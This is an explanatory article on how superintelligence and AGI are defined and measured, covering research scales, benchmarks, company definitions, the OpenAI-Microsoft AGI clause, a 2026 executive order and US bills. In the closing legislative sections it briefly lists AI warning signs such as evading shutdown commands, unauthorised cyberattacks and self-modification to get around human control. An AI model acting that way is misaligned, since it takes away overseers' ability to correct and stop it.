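# Superintelligence claims by closed AI companies: what "smarter than humans" means and how it is measured

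## What superintelligence means in research, and how an AI model is tested

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all areas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable, about equal to people across most cognitive tasks. For years researchers used both terms for machines that nobody had built, but AI companies now use them for their own products and plans. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) includes the full post. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published the same day, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence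 may become relative to people.

Altman's sentence about AI being smarter than people assumes that both can be placed on one scale and that someone can measure where they fall. Researchers have proposed several such scales since the 1960s. The scales differ in what they include, and at least one has no reference point for human intelligence.

### Machines that outdo every person

The oldest definition of superintelligence still in use comes from the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defines it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This standard is very demanding, because a machine fails it if a gifted person can keep up in even one activity. Good cared about the threshold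 because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". But a machine could start the explosion without meeting his definition, for example if it excelled at designing computers but wrote poor poetry.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed the standard in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence, in his definition, greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this wording from him. "Virtually all" leaves room for exceptions. "Greatly" has no number attached, and "humans" could mean the average person or the best one.

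Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A test with no time limit will miss the speed form. Testing one copy of a model at a time could miss the collective form, because a company might run a million copies of a fairly ordinary model and get results that no organisation of people could match.

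### A formula with no human in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, tried to put intelligence into mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote that as a sum:

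$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent: any rule that takes the whole history of what it has observed, done and earned so far, and picks the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment. Guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads is another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
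- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in a given environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term with K in it is a weight. Each additional bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits these numbers but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Because simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations score higher on average.

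The measure ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations scores higher.

But nobody can calculate the number, because K is not computable. No program can take any description and always return the length of the shortest equivalent one, since a shorter candidate may still be running and there is no general way to know whether it will ever finish. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical substitute and acknowledged that building a test from the definition is not straightforward. The weights also depend on the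 reference machine, the idealised computer on which one counts program length, and changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. *Universal Intelligence* treats this as a minor problem for highly capable agents, but only as an expectation, without proof. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but objects to the weights themselves and rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the mathematics. This objection is fundamental because the weights alone decide which environments matter.

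Legg and Hutter could not say where a person would fall on their measure, which they describe as "in no way anthropocentric". This is its worst gap for judging whether a machine is smarter than people, because there is no human score for a machine to beat. People should do well in very simple environments. Their performance in complex ones is hard to know, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, and Legg and Hutter even wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might compare well with us. The scale does have a theoretical top, an ideal agent called AIXI, which is uncomputable.

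### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a universal scale was the wrong aim, because human intelligence is broad but still specialised. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. They handle shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. On this view, intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and the range that interests us is the human one.

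Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks are from those it has seen before. Skill is only the output of that process, and developers can increase it by building in knowledge by hand or adding training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Under his definition, needing that much experience makes the win weaker evidence of intelligence. The program could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

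In 2019, before the current language models, he also judged that deep learning systems generalised only to situations close to their training data, though he allowed that later methods might do better. His definition doesn't depend on that judgement. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, questions the definition itself. It accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

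### Two definitions that lead to a score

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt at a more usable definition. It sorts systems by how well they perform compared with people, and by whether that performance is narrow (limited to a specific set of tasks) or general (across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

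| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
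| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none; the name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for writing in English is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may well be superhuman at a few. A system that slightly outperformed the best person in the world on nearly every task would qualify for Level 5, but it wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires it to "greatly" exceed human performance.

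The grid can be scored in principle, but Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark. They also left open which tasks belong in the general column and what share of them a system has to pass, though they expected a very high percentage, probably short of 100. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replaced the two columns with graded levels of generality. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the original treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. Accounts of where existing systems fall on the original grid also differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the 2023 paper put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI, but the 2023 paper's own grid lists ChatGPT under "Emerging AGI", with competent performance on some tasks.

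The second scoreable definition comes from Hendrycks and his co-authors, a group of more than thirty that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and uses them at least as well. They take the list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists based on over a century of statistical work on which test results rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percentage points. Graders test the model on tasks adapted from human tests and add up the points to get a score out of 100.

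| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

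Both OpenAI models scored zero for memory storage, which is tested with tasks such as summarising the ending of a story the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long prompts and search tools hide such gaps and create an illusion of generality. They also warn that the total score can mislead, because a model could reach 90% with zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

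Anyone can do the grading, which is a strength, but two graders may disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the choices left to the grader, including how to adapt a human test to a machine, how much weight to give each ability and what memory the model may use. The definition is also unclear about whether performance that depends on a person's prompting is enough.

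A simpler limitation for claims about superintelligence is that the scale stops at 100%, which represents one highly proficient, well-educated person. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so a model that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher in that subject.

The published scores are also getting old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still uses the numbers in the October 2025 table. It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole battery on a 2026 model. The original team thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of publication. The 57% score is for a 2025 model and should not be applied to its successors.

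### One imagined system under every definition

Suppose a company announces a system that proves theorems better than any living mathematician. It does office work, such as drafting letters, keeping accounts and arranging meetings, about as well as an average competent employee. It learns nothing after its training ends. Is this system superintelligent?

The system is clearly not superintelligent by Good's definition, because plenty of people are better at office work. It also fails Bostrom's definition, though the phrase "domains of interest" leaves some room for interpretation, since a mathematics department might be interested only in mathematics. Running the system a thousand times faster would not make it a speed superintelligence, because a human mind can learn a new job and this system can't at any speed.

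Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the answer depends on what "learns nothing" means. Their agent is a rule that takes the full history as its input. If the system's internal settings are frozen but it can still read a long record of earlier rounds and adjust what it does, that counts as adaptation under the formula, and the value may be high. If it can't use earlier rounds, it is much like Deep Blue, with large rewards in a few complex environments that carry tiny weights. In either case, nobody could say whether the system had beaten a person.

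Chollet would want to know how much built-in knowledge and training data went into the theorems before giving any credit for them. The system acquires no new skills after training, so its efficiency at acquiring them is then zero. A defender could reply that the intelligence was in the training process, which did turn data into skill. Chollet similarly credits the intelligence in hand-written programs to the engineer. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) instead defines a related quantity, the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. It concludes that a deployed system that has stopped learning has zero acquisition efficiency but "not zero intelligence", because what it has already acquired still counts. That seems closer to how people use the word, since few would say that a mathematician who lost the ability to form new memories had stopped being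 intelligent.

The system has two places on the Levels of AGI grid. As a theorem prover, it is a Superhuman Narrow AI, like AlphaFold. As a generalist, it may be a Competent AGI, if it performs as well as the average skilled adult at most other cognitive tasks as well as at office work. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, but leave open whether any particular task is required. The system can therefore qualify as a Competent AGI only if that prerequisite is read loosely.

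The ten-ability score gives the model 10% for mathematics, the same as GPT-5, and 0% for memory storage, so it can reach 90% at most and is not an AGI by this measure. Its office work barely affects the score, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economically valuable know-how.

So the company could announce a superhuman AI, a critic could answer that it falls short of AGI, and both could be right. They might agree on every test result and disagree only about which definition to use. Companies, contracts and laws add further definitions.

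### How developers build a model, and how anyone tests it

The systems behind most current claims are large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of data. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model makes these predictions, as its "closest approximation of model IQ". Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and acts, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that a computer can check. The developer normally freezes the weights before release, which is one reason a model may not remember earlier conversations.

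Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some well-known ones consist of exam questions, school mathematics problems or short programming exercises. A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during the test. A better harness can raise the score of the same model. The model's settings also affect the score. GPT-5's 57% is for its "Auto" mode, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that in "thinking" mode it often takes a long time to answer, which is a handicap on tests of speed.

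A claim about being smarter than people also needs a human baseline, the performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Such baselines are often weak or missing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels of AGI work, finds that existing efforts "lack robust comparisons to human performance". It also isn't obvious what a fair comparison would be. Morris and colleagues suggest that the informative comparison for a self-driving car may be with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is how people drive. Comparing a model that has tools with a programmer who has no internet access is perhaps similarly odd.

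Even with a good baseline, contamination and saturation can make a benchmark less informative. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memorization. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very similar to the test, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. Saturation occurs when top systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

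Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, is harder to check. Chess is the classic example. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed abilities that people use to play it, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers at the time inferred that a machine would need those abilities to win, but Deep Blue later won by searching through moves. According to Chollet, chess does involve these abilities in humans, but it was a mistake to infer them from a win. The same mistake is possible whenever a machine takes a test designed for people, such as a bar exam or an IQ puzzle.

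### Closed companies, and five questions to ask them

A closed developer is a company that does not publish its models' weights, training data or full training method. Customers can usually send questions to a closed model and read the answers, but they cannot search the training data for leaked test questions. They also cannot use Chollet's measure, because they cannot work out how efficiently the model learned. Sometimes they cannot check the reported figures either. For example, third parties cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity numbers because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language news report from December 2026.

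Here, "for-profit" means that the company sells access to its models and raises money from investors who expect a return. This gives it a motive to pick flattering tests and another to keep details from competitors, but that doesn't make its claims false. OpenAI's essay describes even the company's record of perplexity progress as competitively sensitive, though OpenAI decided to publish it.

When a closed AI company says that a system matches or exceeds human intelligence, people can use five questions to debate the claim with evidence.

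1. Which humans? A model at the 50th percentile of people who know calculus would beat almost everyone in a random sample of the public, and would lose to half of the people who use calculus at work. Both results could appear under the headline "better than humans".

2. Which tasks? A win at mathematics says little about office work, and a set of short questions with known answers says little about a project that takes months. It also matters who chose the tasks, and whether they did so before or after seeing the results.

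3. What conditions? This covers the harness, the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts and the cost, for the people as well as for the model. If the model had a hundred tries and the humans had one, the scores are not comparable.

4. Who measured? The developer may have run the test itself, or a third-party evaluator may have done it, meaning an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. An outside evaluator may still have depended on the developer for access, money or permission to publish.

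5. What can an outsider repeat? With public tasks and downloadable weights, a stranger can rerun the whole test. With a closed model on sale, the stranger can rerun it only while the company keeps that version available. If the model is unreleased, or the test is private, the stranger can inspect whatever the company chose to publish, such as a finished proof, and has to take the rest on trust.

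## The definitions that companies, contracts and governments use

Most company definitions of AGI or superintelligence don't say which humans the AI is compared with, which tasks it is compared on, or both. Some compare AI with Nobel Prize winners, while others name no comparison group. Microsoft uses "superintelligence" for systems that could be specialists in a single field. Since September 2026, the US government has used the term for nearly everything that used to be called AI.

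### What the companies wrote

OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Caporal quotes this definition in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, an article for the investment site The Motley Fool, and notes that the industry has no widely agreed definition.

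The Charter doesn't specify whether to count "most" work by workers or by wages, and the two counts can give different answers. Imagine an economy in which six people do physical jobs for $30,000 a year each and four do desk jobs for $100,000 each. A model that outperforms people only at the desk jobs outperforms four workers out of ten, which is not most of them, but those four earn $400,000 of the $580,000 in total wages, or 69%. The Charter also leaves open whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, and whether a model outperforms a person if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much.

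OpenAI's definition of superintelligence builds on its definition of AGI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, described superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They didn't specify how much more capable a system would have to be, and the threshold for AGI is also undefined.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes it in more detail than any other company definition here:

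- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It can do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can do.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and complete them by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
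- Its developer has enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei calls powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would qualify under all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, or come close. An evaluator could test for it fairly easily by giving the system a research project that takes a good scientist three weeks and assessing the result. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, though in that document the system only had to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners.

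Google DeepMind uses the Levels of AGI grid, which its own researchers devised. In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company says it is preparing for "Exceptional AGI", which is one level below artificial superintelligence on the grid. The plan doesn't claim that any Google model has reached Exceptional AGI.

Meta describes superintelligence differently to the public and to investors. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, saying the technology would help people achieve their goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work, but did not say how capable an assistant must be to count as superintelligent. The annual report that Meta filed for investors in January 2026 defines superintelligence,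 according to Caporal, as AI that surpasses human intelligence. The definition doesn't specify which people or which tasks.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, introduced "humanist superintelligence" in a November 2025 essay. He means very advanced AI that always serves people, within limits, and often in a single domain. He explicitly rejects an unbounded, highly autonomous system, which is close to what Amodei describes. One of his examples is medicine. A few months earlier, Microsoft had reported that its MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for 21 practising doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI tools, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with normal medical practice. Even if it outperformed doctors under normal conditions, it would count only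 as a superhuman narrow AI on the Levels of AGI grid.

Two companies founded to build very advanced AI have published no definition of superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced in June 2024 that a safe superintelligence would be its one goal and product, but did not describe what would count as one. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, says its mission is to understand the universe. In April 2024 Musk said that AGI, if defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, would probably arrive the next year or within two years. He did not name any tasks such an AI would have to do, so people can still argue about whether the forecast failed.

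Opponents of superintelligence use a stricter definition than most of the companies trying to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It describes the companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This wording is close to Bostrom's, and it excludes a model that matches the best people at every task but does not clearly surpass them. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's demand to prohibit development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The draft names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those behind the demand.

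| Term | Human comparator | Range of tasks | Autonomy required? | What would show that a system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | "humans", not specified | most economically valuable work | yes, "highly autonomous" | people do better at most paid work, by some agreed count |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Nobel Prize winners | most relevant fields, and any work done on a computer | yes, for up to weeks | top scientists do better in most fields, or it can't finish a weeks-long task alone |
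| Exceptional AGI (Google DeepMind) | 99th percentile of skilled adults | a wide range of non-physical tasks | no | it scores below the 99th percentile on many such tasks |
| Personal superintelligence (Zuckerberg's letter) | none | whatever the user wants to do | not stated | nothing specific |
| Superintelligence (Meta's annual report) | "human intelligence" | not stated | not stated | nothing specific |
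| Humanist superintelligence (Microsoft) | experts in the field, judging by the medical example | often one domain | no, and a high degree of it is unwelcome | experts do better in that domain, or the system works against people |
| Safe superintelligence (Safe Superintelligence) | none | not stated | not stated | nothing specific |
| AGI (Musk) | the smartest human | not stated | not stated | the smartest person does better, on tasks that nobody has named |
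| Superintelligence (2025 statement) | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | not stated | some people keep up with it on a substantial share of cognitive tasks |

For four of the nine terms, either no result would count against a claim, or people would first have to agree on which tasks to test. An outsider could start designing a test for the other five, though each still needs someone to supply a number or a list. Even so, Microsoft's definition includes a promise that no test can confirm, because a system that has served people well so far may not always do so.

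### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a large amount of money depended on OpenAI's definition of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received licences to its technology. OpenAI stated on its website that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. The board's decision could therefore deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's best models just as they became most valuable.

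Other terms are known only from press reports. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to receive. In June 2025 the magazine Wired described this profit threshold as a separate test called "sufficient AGI", which needed Microsoft's agreement and existed alongside the board's power to declare AGI under the Charter. The companies have not published the full contract, so it is uncertain how the profit threshold and the board's power were related.

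The reported profit test is far more precise than anything in the Charter, and accountants could apply it, but it is a poor test of intelligence. A mediocre model could earn $100 billion by carrying advertising for a billion people, and a brilliant one could fall short of that because competitors had forced its price down. The threshold makes sense as a way to protect investors, because OpenAI could not use a scientific-sounding announcement to escape the agreement before its backers had a chance of being paid.

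In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

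The panel would have been an improvement because it took the decision away from the party with the most to gain. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a definition to apply. To judge whether a model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, they would first have had to decide whether to count "most" by wages or by workers, as in the example of the ten-person economy. Their answer could have ended a revenue stream worth billions of dollars.

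They never had to give one. In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses. The payments therefore no longer depended on AGI when Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" in September 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. It is unclear whether the separate rule about research methods survived.

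### "Super Intelligence" as the government's word for AI

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Federal agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change old regulations, contracts or grants. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes the order's full text.

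The order gives Super Intelligence the meaning that federal law already gives artificial intelligence. *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The system takes in information about its surroundings, turns it into a model automatically, and uses the model to produce options.

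A film recommendation service fits this description because it takes in viewers' ratings, builds a model of their tastes and suggests what to watch next. It is therefore a Super Intelligence in federal usage, although it would not be one under any of the researchers' definitions. The statutory definition deliberately makes no comparison with people. Congress needed a term broad enough to cover AI research programmes and standards, which may be needed for weak systems too.

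The order's first section justifies the new name by saying that "today's frontier systems" do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. That argument might support a special name for the most capable models, but the order applies the name to all AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump giving a simpler reason: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." A week earlier, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from the progressive news site Common Dreams, took his remarks as a sign that he did not know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning in AI.

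The change may also have had a political motive. The Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve public opinion and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter AI guardrails.

The order has little legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. Trump went further on 8 October, posting that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term "THE ENEMY". Agencies have begun to comply, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary technical standards for AI. On the day of the order, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so the new term also appears in a document about frontier models.

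This could easily mislead readers. An agency could officially say that it "uses Super Intelligence" to answer questions about passports even if the system is no smarter than a human clerk. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, warns that federal terms may also come to differ from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes.

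### The missing federal definition, and the SEC

The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send the president proposed legislation defining Super Intelligence in a way that "reflects the capabilities" in the first section. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and list the changes that other statutes would need.

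Kratsios had until 28 November 2026 to deliver a proposal, and it is unclear whether he did. As Arnold & Porter noted in early November, the order does not require the proposal to be made public, and only Congress can change the statutory definition.

If Congress replaced the current definition of artificial intelligence with one that covered only systems that outperform people, laws that rely on the current definition would stop applying to film recommenders and to hiring programs that reject job applicants no better than a manager would. If Congress instead added Super Intelligence as a second category, those laws would keep their scope, but someone would have to decide which systems belonged in the new category. That would require a test, and the executive order doesn't suggest one.

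On the day the deadline ran out, Trump criticised a Fox News host in a social media post for saying "artificial". He wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reproduces the post. The SEC regulates what public companies tell investors. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately provided details. It is still unclear whether the SEC has done anything.

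According to the same report, the SEC could issue staff guidance, or its staff could question companies whose filings use the old term. It could also use its power to define terms and tell companies that a similar term might mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including an analysis of the costs to companies. Someone could then challenge the rule in court as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

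If the SEC required companies to call AI "super intelligence", the president's term, it would damage one of the few records of how companies discuss superintelligence when they face legal liability for misleading investors. Caporal reports that The Motley Fool searched SEC filings from January 2023 to mid-October 2026 for "AGI", "superintelligence" and three related terms, and found 29 companies using them about their own business. In annual reports filed in 2026, 437 of the 515 companies in two major stock indexes mentioned AI. All 437 would have to write "super intelligence" instead, even for software as ordinary as a supermarket's stock-control system. Only a space would distinguish that term from "superintelligence", which Meta uses for technology it says will surpass human intelligence.

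### A ban that needs a definition

While the administration was applying the word "superintelligence" to ordinary software, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill was introduced as S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September and as H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

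The definition changed in those three weeks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's full text was not yet public when Sanders announced it. A summary from that day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, covered AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The earlier wording would have banned AGI as most researchers use the term, while the later wording would allow a system that equals people without surpassing them.

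The new wording still doesn't specify which humans AI is compared with. If it means the median skilled adult, a Competent AGI on the Levels of AGI grid could be illegal as soon as it did slightly better than the median. If it means the best person in each field, only a Level 5 system would qualify. This gap matters much more here than in a company's press release, because a person who recklessly breaks certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and US courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give fair notice of what it forbids.

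Under the release's alternative test, an AI counts as superintelligence if it "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. A system has to meet only one of the two tests, so it could qualify without being generally intelligent. For example, a program that could design and release a catastrophic virus would qualify even if it could do little else. That makes sense for a law about danger, but a regulator's finding of "superintelligence" under this law would not necessarily show that a machine was smarter than people.

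The ban would also cover less capable systems that show certain warning signs. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Chinese-language news report, lists signs such as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Evaluators can test for most of these without deciding how intelligent the system is.

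The bill's only number applies to a different category, "advanced" AI systems. The bill would pause work on these systems until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines them as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust every year. One Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, one chip would take about 800 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would take about 29 days.

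A computing threshold is practical because a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross it, and inspectors can check chips and electricity bills. But it doesn't measure intelligence. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would put it above the threshold, yet GPT-4 scored only 27% on the ten-ability test of AGI. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model with fewer operations, which is presumably why the bill provides for yearly adjustment.

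An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a federal testing programme. Its threshold for advanced AI is ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the features of superintelligence in the bill: operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control. A system that answered questions brilliantly but never acted by itself would seem to fall outside this definition, though it could still be illegal under the Sanders and Casar bill.

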